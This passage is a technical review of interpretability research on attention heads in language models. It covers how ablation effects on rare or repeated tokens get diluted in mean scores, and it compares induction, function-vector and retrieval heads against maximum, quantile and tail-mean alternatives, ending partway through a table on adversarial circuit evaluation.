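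To test the link with frequency, they ranked the 50 prompt tokens of each paragraph from rarest to most common and added up the attention each head gave to each rank when the model was about to produce the first new token. For this head, the correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97. Because this correlation compares totals over many paragraphs, it can be nearly perfect even if the head often gives little attention to the rarest token in individual paragraphs. The totals also cover their whole collection, in which only about 3% of paragraphs were memorized. The head's attention to rare tokens is therefore a general tendency, like that of the translation head, and doesn't show that the head has a special effect on memorized text.

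Removing the head would test its role more directly, but Stoehr and colleagues don't report doing this. They did swap internal activations between original paragraphs and copies with one token changed, and they note that this method pointed to other components. The head may well contribute to recitation, but the evidence for that comes mostly from gradients and attention patterns.

A fixed preference in their weights could partly explain why some heads attend to rare words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits attention scores into several terms, one of which acts as a bias toward particular tokens. In several heads, this term tends to be higher for rarer tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68 for one head and −0.31 for another. The entries of rare tokens' raw embeddings also vary more, but the model's normalization step makes all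 the embeddings about equally long, so vector length alone probably doesn't explain the preference.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu found a group of neurons in the last feed-forward layer that strongly influence the loss on rare tokens, and tested whether particular heads supply those neurons with information. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. In Pythia, disabling the most influential head lowered the neurons' activation by 7.8%, hardly more than the 7.1% for a randomly chosen head. Disabling every head in a layer lowered it by 42.1%. The results for GPT-2 XL were almost the same.

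Liu concludes that models have no dedicated attention route for rare tokens, but the ablations covered only layers 20 to 30, and the other studies found heads that attend to rare tokens in the first layers. The ablation formula also sets a head's scores to zero before the softmax, which would make the head attend equally to all tokens instead of removing its output. Liu measured the average activation of a group of neurons, so a head that greatly improved the prediction of a few rare tokens could look the same as a randomly chosen head.

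## Heads that matter for repeated text and late positions

A name that is rare in the language overall may appear dozens of times in one document. Researchers know much more about heads that respond to such repetition than about heads that respond to rarity. The best-known type is the induction head, which does little until something in the text repeats. Its average effect therefore depends on how long and repetitive the text is.

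### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kovacs" and, some sentences later, "Marta" again, and each name is a single token. Two heads in different layers help the model predict "Kovacs" next.

1. At the first "Kovacs", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. This is a previous-token head. The vector at "Kovacs" now carries the information that "Marta" came before it.
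2. At the second "Marta", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that came right after "Marta". The best match is the first "Kovacs", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, "Kovacs".

The first step is necessary because a key in the first layer contains no information about the preceding token. One-layer transformers therefore don't form induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by letting each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

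$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and models with more layers made the same improvement earlier in training.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing the same thing. At the second "Marta", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Marta" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after the first "Marta".

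Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing the language doesn't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. But heads that pass this test can also respond to looser kinds of repetition. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one of them matched words in a sentence with their translations in English, French and German. Another read lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number stood for a combination of categories such as month and animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. A slice mean that counted only exact repeats as triggers would miss these cases.

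### Removing heads and comparing losses token by token

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models with one to six layers, at many points during training. They ran each ablated model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on one randomly chosen token per text, using the same token from each text every time. Each ablation therefore gave a list of 10,000 per-token effects.

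Their main results come from what they call pattern-preserving ablation. They first ran the intact model and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to use the saved weights. This removes the head's contribution to the content that later heads pass on, but keeps its influence on where they attend.

This matters a great deal for previous-token heads, which contribute to induction by determining where the later head attends. In the example, pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head would leave the induction head's attention on "Kovacs", so the prediction would change little. A full ablation would let the attention change too. Pattern-preserving ablation can therefore give a low score to a head that induction depends on.

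To summarize the 10,000 effects, Olsson and colleagues used a short period early in training when induction heads form and the models rapidly get better at using context. They calculated how much the loss on each token changed over this period and scaled the list of changes so that their squares sum to one. With $v_t$ as the scaled change on token $t$, a head's score is

$$\sum_t v_t\, d(h,t).$$

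This score gives the most weight to tokens whose losses changed most during the transition. If every token had the same weight, it would be proportional to the mean score. Removing an induction head tends to raise the loss on tokens where the transition had lowered it, so induction heads get negative scores.

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes during the transition were on tokens that occur several times. The model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears repeatedly. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Induction heads can therefore make predictions worse on some of the tokens where they act, as the copy-suppression head L10H7 can.

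But this example compares two stages of training and doesn't isolate any one head. For the ablations, Olsson and colleagues computed 10,000 effects for every head but published scores rather than the distribution of effects over tokens.

### The in-context learning score

Their second summary, the in-context learning score, is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. The score is negative when the model predicts later tokens better, but people usually quote its size. In models with at least two layers, that size grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the transition. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models ranging from small two-layer ones to one with 13 billion parameters.

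The effect of an ablation on this score is a difference between two slice means. If $L$ is the average loss with the head and $L'$ the average loss without it, then

$$(L'_{500} - L'_{50}) - (L_{500} - L_{50}) = \bar d_{500}(h) - \bar d_{50}(h),$$

where $\bar d_{500}(h)$ is the head's average per-token effect at position 500. A head that is equally useful at both positions gets zero, however useful it is. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.10 nats at position 50 and by 0.04 at position 500, the model appears to get better at in-context learning without it, although its predictions are worse at both positions.

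Olsson and colleagues found that in small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. They suggest that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context, so context makes a bigger difference when an ablation damages that general knowledge.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its larger models, where the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is only correlational. It also notes that removing one head at a time can hide the importance of heads that do similar things.

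### Why position matters

The further into a text a word occurs, the more likely it is to have appeared before. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000 and its occurrences are independent. The chance that it has appeared before position $t$ is $1 - 0.999^{\,t-1}$, which is 5% at position 50, 39% at position 500 and 98% at position 4,000. Names and technical terms cluster in real documents, as Church found, so the actual numbers would differ. Very common words repeat almost immediately, but many different words can follow "the", so finding an earlier "the" is less useful for predicting the next word.

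The length of the evaluation texts therefore affects the mean score. Averaged over all positions, the chance that this word has already appeared is 6% in texts of 128 tokens and 76% in texts of 4,096 tokens. A head that acts only when this word repeats could score about twelve times higher on the longer texts, even if its effect at each repeat is the same.

If a head has no effect without its trigger, its average effect at position $t$ is

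$$\bar d_t(h) = r_t\, m_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the share of texts in which the trigger is present at that position and $m_t$ is the average effect when it is. A rise from 0.02 to 0.08 nats could mean that the trigger became four times as common, say from 1% to 4% of texts with an effect of 2 nats each time. It could also mean that the effect became four times as large. Both are plausible. Several earlier copies give a head more evidence about what comes next, which could increase $m_t$. But a long context also gives the model other ways to predict the same token, and a head's push changes the loss less when the model is already confident. A curve of average effects by position can't separate the two.

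### Heads that carry a task

Function-vector heads, like induction heads, draw on earlier text. They carry a representation of the task from the examples in a prompt to the place where the model must answer. If the prompt contains "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the task is to give the opposite of a word, and the model should answer "late". It can't copy this answer from earlier text because "late" hasn't appeared.

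Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over intact prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and replaced the head's output with the average from the intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

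$$P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector and induction scores. But the two scores are related. The top heads of either type typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's score, so removing induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while protecting the top 2% of heads of the other type. They replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with averages and measured two things:

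- accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt
- the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500, on 10,000 texts from the Pile

Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type affected the loss difference about as much as removing random heads.

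The same ablations therefore rank the two types of head differently depending on which tokens are measured. Task accuracy is measured only on the answer at the end of each prompt, where the task representation is essential. The loss difference is measured on ordinary text, which often repeats names and phrases but rarely contains lists of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt argue that this explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, since both groups used "in-context learning" to describe different measurements. Yin and Steinhardt report averages over tasks and over tokens at two positions, not the distribution over individual tokens.

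In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. A head's trigger can therefore change during training, so a score from an early checkpoint may not describe the head's later behavior.

### Effects along a whole document

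*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published in October 2026, measured the effect of removing each type of head at every position up to 4,096. It compared three models with about 3 billion parameters. The first is an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second is a depth-grown model, which started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers during training. The third is a looped model, which runs one block of eight layers twice.

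The researchers removed 9% of the heads in each model, or about 51 of 576, again protecting the top heads of the other type. They averaged the rise in loss at each position over 10,000 documents. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads early in the documents, but that harm then mostly leveled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position, as expected if more and more tokens have something earlier to match. It eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model.

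In the ordinary model, removing the induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more than removing the function-vector heads did, even though the function-vector heads mattered more for the loss. This can happen because the score is the difference in loss between two positions. For example, if removing the function-vector heads adds 0.20 nats at both position 50 and position 500, the score doesn't change. If removing the induction heads adds 0.05 nats at position 50 and 0.12 at position 500, the score changes by 0.07, so the less important group looks more important. A small effect on the score therefore doesn't mean that a head is unimportant on ordinary text.

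Each of these curves is still an average over a slice of the data for a whole group of heads, so it can't show whether the effect is small in every document or large in a few.

### When other heads take over

Testing an induction head on text where nearly every token is a trigger avoids diluting its effect. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this with prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that can copy can easily predict the second. Wang defines the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 Small, the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40 nats.

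Wang chose the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the correct token in the first block, then replaced their outputs with averages and recorded how much of the gain disappeared. Wang also removed larger groups of heads, found from the weights alone. Two heads are strongly connected if the directions one writes to in the residual stream line up with the directions the other reads. Clustering the heads by these connections gave several communities, and Wang removed the one with the most induction heads.

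| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

The table gives the share of the gain that each ablation destroyed. A figure above 100% means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In three of the models, one or two of the five induction heads lie outside the community.

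The five heads account for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The top figure, from GPT-Neo, is doubtful because removing 32 random heads outside the community also destroyed 63.5% of the gain, and Wang treats that model as a caveat. The highest figure among the other models is 60.8%. Removing the five heads therefore never eliminated copying, and in two models it barely reduced it. Other heads must be able to do much of the same copying.

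Model size may explain part of the variation, since five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 Large. It can't explain all of it, because five heads are an even smaller share of those in Pythia-2.8B, where removing them eliminated 41.3% of the gain. Wang also selected the heads by their attention, so the five in GPT-2 Large may not be the ones that contribute most to copying.

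The effects of removing different groups of heads, separately and in combination, give some indication of how the heads work together. If either of two heads could do a job alone, removing one would do no damage, but removing both would stop the model from doing the job. If one head supplied the other with information it needed, removing either would be enough to stop it. A combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects therefore suggests that the heads back each other up, and a smaller one suggests that they depend on each other.

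GPT-2 Small seems to have both heads that depend on each other and heads that back each other up. Removing the five induction heads destroys 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 heads in the community destroys 72.9%. These add up to far more than the 94.7% destroyed by removing all 30, which makes sense if some of the 25 supply the induction heads with information about previous tokens. There is also strong evidence of backup among the 25. Removing the main previous-token head, L4H11, destroys only 1.9% of the gain and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%. The 13.5% is not a precise measure of what those 24 heads do, because removing one random set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1%. Removing random sets matched to all 25 never destroyed more than 3.5%.

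A substantial effect can also look small as a percentage of the gain. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the five heads reduced the gain by only 4.7%, but it raised the loss on the second block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token from 0.82 to 0.54. The percentage is small because the gain is more than 12 nats, far more than a head could contribute on most tokens of ordinary text.

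Wang also tested GPT-2 Small on ordinary text. Removing the five induction heads raised the loss by 0.09 nats on a sample of the Pile, compared with 7.44 nats on the repeated block. If the removal raised the loss by 7.44 nats on some Pile tokens and had no effect on the rest, the affected tokens would make up 1.2% of the sample. The true share is probably larger, because natural text contains other clues to a repeated word, so the effect on each token should be smaller. Measuring that share would require the losses on individual tokens, but Wang reports only averages for each block and for the Pile sample.

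Backup is a different problem from dilution. Averaging only over repeated tokens keeps the other tokens from diluting a head's effect, but L4H11 still looks unimportant even on entirely repeated text. Detecting its contribution requires removing it along with the heads that can replace it. The depth-grown model may be especially prone to this. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer model. They trained separately after the copying, but if they still do similar work, removing any one of them might have little effect.

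### Finding an answer in a long document

In long documents, heads can also find a relevant passage thousands of tokens back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified such heads in models from four families and called them retrieval heads. Researchers usually test for them by hiding a short statement, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking the model a question about it. A retrieval head attends to a word in the needle as the model writes that word in its answer. An induction head can also meet this criterion when it copies from the needle.

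Fewer than 5% of heads were retrieval heads, and some of them acted only in certain contexts. Removing the retrieval heads made the models fail to find the information and invent answers, while removing random other heads did not affect retrieval. These results cover retrieval accuracy but don't include a distribution of losses over tokens. *DySCO* (2026) presents a method for improving answers about long texts. It instead selects heads that attend from a question to relevant passages in realistic tasks, whether or not they copy a word.

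The original criterion fails when the answer isn't next to the words that identify it. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the logit of "Yuki". Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score what a head writes as well as where it attends. Their method is called LOCOS. When the model produces the answer token $y$, the contribution of a head from position $j$ is

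$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. They add up $\phi_j$ over the needle, subtract the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the surrounding text, and average the result over all correct answer tokens. Heads that promote the answer regardless of the needle therefore get a low score.

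This score is a head's direct effect averaged over only the tokens where the model has just found an answer in the text, so a head that acts nowhere else can still score high.

To check the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with that head's average query. The head still writes to the residual stream, but where it attends no longer depends on the current token. The table shows the results of doing this to 50 heads of Qwen3-8B.

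| Test | Intact model | 50 LOCOS heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa: questions that share few words with the needle | 0.401 | 0.000 |
| MuSiQue: combining facts from several paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong: following objects through a long story | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The first row shows overlap with the correct answer, and the other two show accuracy. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the 2024 criterion lowered the NoLiMa score only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. The ablated model stayed near its original accuracy on questions such as which country Paris is in, on other factual questions, and on addition and subtraction. A researcher who judged these heads by short factual questions and arithmetic would conclude that the model doesn't need them.

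As a control, the researchers ablated heads that raise the answer's logit mainly through text outside the needle. The NoLiMa score stayed near its original level, so the heads LOCOS selects matter because they draw on the needle, not just because they raise the answer's logit.

The results are less consistent in other models. Across six models tested on MuSiQue and BABILong, ablating the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the twelve comparisons and did more damage than the alternatives in six. On MuSiQue, heads chosen by the 2024 criterion mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 or more heads chosen by an attention-only version of LOCOS also did more damage on NoLiMa than removing those chosen by the full method.

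All of these are average task scores for groups of heads, with no losses for individual tokens. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by their individual causal effects instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They recommend treating the LOCOS heads as a set that matters collectively, since a high LOCOS score doesn't show that the model depends on any one of them.

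## Maximum, quantile and worst-case scores

Most of the experiments so far report an average over all tokens, one position or a set of questions. A researcher who has kept a head's per-token effects can summarize them in other ways, several of which distinguish head A from head B. Both heads have a mean score of 0.01, but head A's effect is 2 nats on 0.5% of tokens, while head B's is 0.01 nats on all of them.

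### The alternatives applied to heads A and B

The maximum is the largest effect on any token in the sample:

$$M(h) = \max_t d(h,t).$$

The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the smallest value that covers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens. With $\alpha = 0.99$ it is the 99th percentile, and people in finance call it value at risk:

$$Q_\alpha(h) = \min\{x : \text{at least a fraction } \alpha \text{ of tokens have } d(h,t) \le x\}.$$

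The tail mean is the average effect over the worst-affected fraction $1-\alpha$ of tokens. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025), which uses it to filter out a model's less reliable answers, writes it as an average of quantiles:

$$T_\alpha(h) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q_u(h)\,du.$$

One can also count the share of tokens whose effect exceeds some threshold $c$, or take a weighted mean:

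$$S_c(h) = \frac{\#\{t : d(h,t) > c\}}{N}, \qquad W(h) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, d(h,t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary mean score. Weights of 1 on a chosen kind of token and 0 on the rest give the slice mean for that kind.

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.01 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2 | 0.01 |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
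| Tail mean, worst 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0.01 |
| Slice mean on head A's trigger | 2 | 0.01 |
| Share of tokens above 0.1 nats | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share of tokens above 0.005 nats | 0.5% | 100% |
| Weighted mean, trigger tokens counted ten times | 0.096 | 0.01 |

Head A ranks above head B on most of these scores, but below it on the 99th percentile and the share above 0.005 nats. The share above a threshold doesn't depend on how far the effect exceeds it, so a head with an effect of 20 nats on 0.5% of tokens gets the same score as head A. If removing a head never lowers the loss, the area under the curve of $S_c$ against $c$ equals the mean score. Plotting the whole curve therefore shows how effects of different sizes contribute to the mean, and there is no need to choose a single threshold.

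### Quantiles and tail means

The 99th percentile misses head A because 99.5% of its effects are zero. If the trigger covered just over 1% of tokens, the score would jump from 0 to 2. A quantile close to such a jump also varies widely between samples. In samples of 10,000 tokens, head A's 99.5th percentile is 2 slightly less than half of the time and 0 otherwise. The tail mean rises in proportion to the number of triggered tokens until they fill the tail, so it has no such jump.

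Head A's score depends on how the tail mean is defined. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), on training models to cope with hard tasks, defines it as the average of all values at or above the quantile. This matches the formula above for a continuous distribution, but not for head A. Its 99th percentile is 0 and every token's effect is at least 0, so the tail would contain every token and the score would be the plain mean of 0.01. Sorting the tokens and averaging exactly the top 1% avoids this.

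Even with the right definition, the tail mean adds little to the ordinary mean when the trigger occurs on a smaller share of tokens than the tail covers. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which presents a method for measuring rare failures of AI agents, points out that the two then move exactly together. If removing a head affects fewer than 1% of tokens and never lowers the loss, the tail mean over the worst 1% is 100 times the mean score, so both scores rank such heads the same way. A head whose removal adds 20 nats on 0.05% of tokens has a tail mean of 1, the same as head A. Averaging over the worst 0.1% separates them, giving 2 for head A and 10 for the other. It therefore makes sense to report the tail mean for several widths.

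The tail mean helps when effects have opposite signs. For the variant of head A whose removal slightly helps on all the other tokens, the mean score is close to zero, but the tail mean over the worst 1% is still 0.995. But the tail mean leaves out the harm a head does, so for heads like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small one would also want the average over the opposite tail.

Tail means also behave better than quantiles when a researcher removes several heads. Suppose three heads each have the same effect as head A but different triggers, and their effects simply add up. Each has a 99th percentile of 0, but removing all three affects 1.5% of tokens and raises the 99th percentile to 2. The tail means over the worst 1% are 1 for each head and 2 for the three together. When effects add up, the tail mean for a group can never exceed the sum of the separate tail means. This is one of the properties of a coherent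 risk measure, a term from risk theory that *ESLM* (2025) also applies to the tail mean. *ESLM* uses quantiles and tail means of per-token scores to focus the training of language models on difficult tokens. The bound is not guaranteed if heads back each other up, because removing two of them can then do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

### Weighting tokens by what a unit does

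A slice mean would give the clearest answer for head A, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Yu, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, let an algorithm find the kinds of token instead. Their method, FANG, scores neurons in feed-forward layers, not attention heads, but the same idea could apply to heads. It has four steps:

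1. In each layer, sort the tokens into clusters according to the vectors that enter the feed-forward layer.
2. For each neuron $j$ and cluster $C_k$, estimate how much the neuron matters there.
3. Assign each neuron to the group for one cluster, with equally many neurons per group. Set aside a further group of neurons that matter for several clusters, and don't prune those.
4. When scoring a group's neurons for pruning, give more weight to tokens from its own cluster and from similar ones.

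The estimate in the second step is

$$s_{k,j} = \frac{1}{N_{C_k}} \sum_{i \in C_k} \left| h_{i,j}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{i,j}} \right|,$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$ and $N_{C_k}$ is the number of tokens in the cluster. Each term approximates the absolute change in loss from zeroing the neuron, so $s_{k,j}$ is a slice mean of absolute effects. The weights in the fourth step come from a softmax over the distances $D_{k,j}$ between clusters:

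$$\alpha_{k,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(-\frac{D_{k,j}}{\tau}\right).$$

For Llama 2 7B, Yu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 9. Tokens in a cluster at distance 9 from the group's own cluster would then get $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of the group's own tokens. If head A's trigger tokens got the full weight and all others 37%, its score would rise only from 0.01 to 0.027.

Yu and colleagues compared several weightings on Llama 2 7B after pruning 30% or 40% of it. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests.

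| Tokens with the most weight | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own cluster and similar ones | 59.83 | 54.96 |
| None (equal weights) | 59.47 | 54.77 |
| The least similar clusters | 59.05 | 52.44 |
| Only the group's own cluster | 55.90 | 51.01 |

The pure slice mean did worst by several points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of tokens it covers. A neuron that matters most for one kind of text probably matters somewhat for other kinds too, and a score based on one slice leaves that out. Reweighting gained at most 0.4 points over equal weights, which is weak evidence that mild reweighting finds important units that an average misses.

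Seven clusters per layer are also very coarse for a trigger as rare as head A's. If all of its trigger tokens fell into one cluster with a seventh of the text, the slice mean for that cluster would be 0.07, far below 2. The clusters also depend on the text used to form them. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared the groups of neurons that FANG formed from Wikipedia articles with those it formed from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The groups scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

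### How existing methods combine prompts

Attribution patching is a fast method for estimating the effect of every component in a model from its gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect over pairs of prompts. In each pair, they replace the component's output on one prompt with its output on the other. But their estimate takes the absolute value before averaging:

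$$c(n) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[I(n)]\,\big|, \qquad \hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat I(n)|\,\big].$$

$I(n)$ is the effect of replacing component $n$ on one pair, and $\hat I(n)$ is the gradient-based estimate of it. As in the score of Michel and colleagues, taking the absolute value first prevents cancellation between prompts, which Kramár and colleagues found to be frequent. They measure cancellation with a ratio, defined as one minus the quotient of the absolute value of the summed effects and the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Computed over tokens, the ratio is 0 for heads A and B and 0.997 for the variant of head A whose removal slightly helps on other tokens.

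Neither formula prevents dilution. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a component with a significant effect on a single prompt, such as one that responds only to a particular name, won't get a high importance score. They saw this in a few instances and leave open whether it is a problem, since that depends on the researcher's goal. One of their test sets has 120 pairs built from six names. A component that acts only when one particular name is the right answer would act on 20 pairs, so its average would be a sixth of its effect on those pairs.

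They also calculate an upper limit on the effects of components that the fast method might have missed. This is a worst case over components, but each component's effect is still an average over prompts, so the limit doesn't rule out a large effect on a single prompt.

Limited searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that ranks attention heads by the maximum, a quantile or the tail mean of their ablation effects. Causal Attribution Pruning takes a median, which gives rare effects even less influence than a mean does. The closest uses of a maximum are in methods that save memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys and values. *KVzip* (2025) has the model repeat a text and scores each stored key and value by the most attention it receives at any point, so a single use is enough for a high score. But it ranks stored tokens rather than heads, and it uses attention rather than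 loss. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) scores heads with a maximum, but takes it over the heads that share a set of stored keys and values, not over tokens.

### Maxima grow with the sample

The maximum depends on how much text the researcher used, which is one reason to avoid it as a score. If a head's effects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01 nats, the largest of 1,000 independent effects averages 0.075 nats and the largest of a million averages 0.144. If they follow the 80–20 Pareto distribution, ten times as much text makes the typical maximum about seven times as large. Maxima from studies that used different amounts of text therefore aren't comparable. Quantiles and tail means, by contrast, approach fixed values as the sample grows.

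A head's maximum score depends on a single token, which might be a typing error or a fragment of garbled text. The score might also reflect damage from the ablation itself. The maximum is therefore better for finding examples than for ranking heads. A researcher can read the text around the highest-scoring token, which may suggest a trigger to test.

A tail mean is less sensitive to single tokens, but it is no easier to estimate than the mean when the trigger is rare. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, head A's mean score and its tail mean over the worst 1% both have a relative error of 45%. One could run a short pilot to see where a head acts, then sample more text of that kind. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* does something similar for AI agents, and warns that a short pilot can miss a rare outcome and leave too few samples for it. A head whose trigger is missing from the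 pilot could likewise get too few samples.

### Tokens chosen for a large effect look larger than they are

Suppose a head has no real effect on any token, but the noise from resample ablation has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The mean over 10,000 tokens would be close to zero, but the tail mean over the worst 1% would be 0.27 nats, and the maximum would typically be about 0.39. This head would therefore rank well above head B by tail mean.

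The same bias inflates measurements of real effects. If the true effects vary across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats and the noise is equally large, the measured effect on the top 1% averages 0.38 nats, but the true effect on those tokens averages only 0.19. Choosing the tokens with one set of replacements and measuring the effect on them with another removes this bias. In the example of the useless head, the second measurement would average zero.

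Zero and mean ablation give the same result on every run, so there are no fresh replacements to draw. Selection can still mislead a researcher who generalizes from the top tokens. The effect on a token depends partly on which word happened to come next, and the top tokens are those where that word made the effect large. If many of them follow an opening bracket, for example, the average effect after all opening brackets is probably much smaller than the effect on those top tokens. To check, a researcher can look for patterns in half of the documents and calculate the slice mean for each pattern in the other half. Splitting the text by document is better than splitting it by token because triggers cluster in documents.

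Almost any disturbance of the residual stream will hurt some tokens a lot, and using held-out text doesn't solve this problem. A sham ablation gives a baseline. Instead of removing the head's output, the researcher adds a random vector of the same size as the change the ablation would have made, then calculates the same score. If the head's tail mean isn't clearly above the sham's, the large effects may have nothing to do with what the head does. Adler and colleagues used this type of control in their test of position information, though they compared averages.

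### When the plain mean is the right score

The mean is the right score if only the total loss matters and the evaluation text matches what people will use the model for. Removing either head A or head B adds about 10,000 nats over a million tokens, so by this standard the two heads are equally important, and a tail score that favors head A is wrong.

But people usually care about more than total loss. Removing head A sharply lowers the probability of the correct token where the head acts, so the model's top choice may change, which could make about 5,000 tokens in a million wrong. Removing head B rarely changes the top choice. This difference matters a great deal if those 5,000 tokens are digits in phone numbers or doses of medicine. A head's share of the total loss is also not the relevant quantity for understanding what the head does.

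Tail scores also need suitable text. If head A's trigger covered 5% of tokens instead of 0.5%, its tail mean over the worst 1% would double to 2. If the text never contained the trigger, every score in the table would be zero or undefined.

### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

The most thorough use of high percentiles in this area concerns circuits. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three circuits from earlier work. Each is supposed to be the part of a small model that performs a certain task:

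- In the name-completion task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".
- In the docstring task, a four-layer model reads a Python function with a partial description of its parameters and should name the next parameter.
- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should continue with a number above 94.

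They kept the circuit and resample-ablated everything else, replacing its activations with the model's activations on a second prompt for the same task. They then calculated the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's. A large value means the circuit leaves out something the model relies on for that prompt. Combining each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts gave a million pairs per task.

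| KL divergence | Name completion | Docstring | Greater-than |
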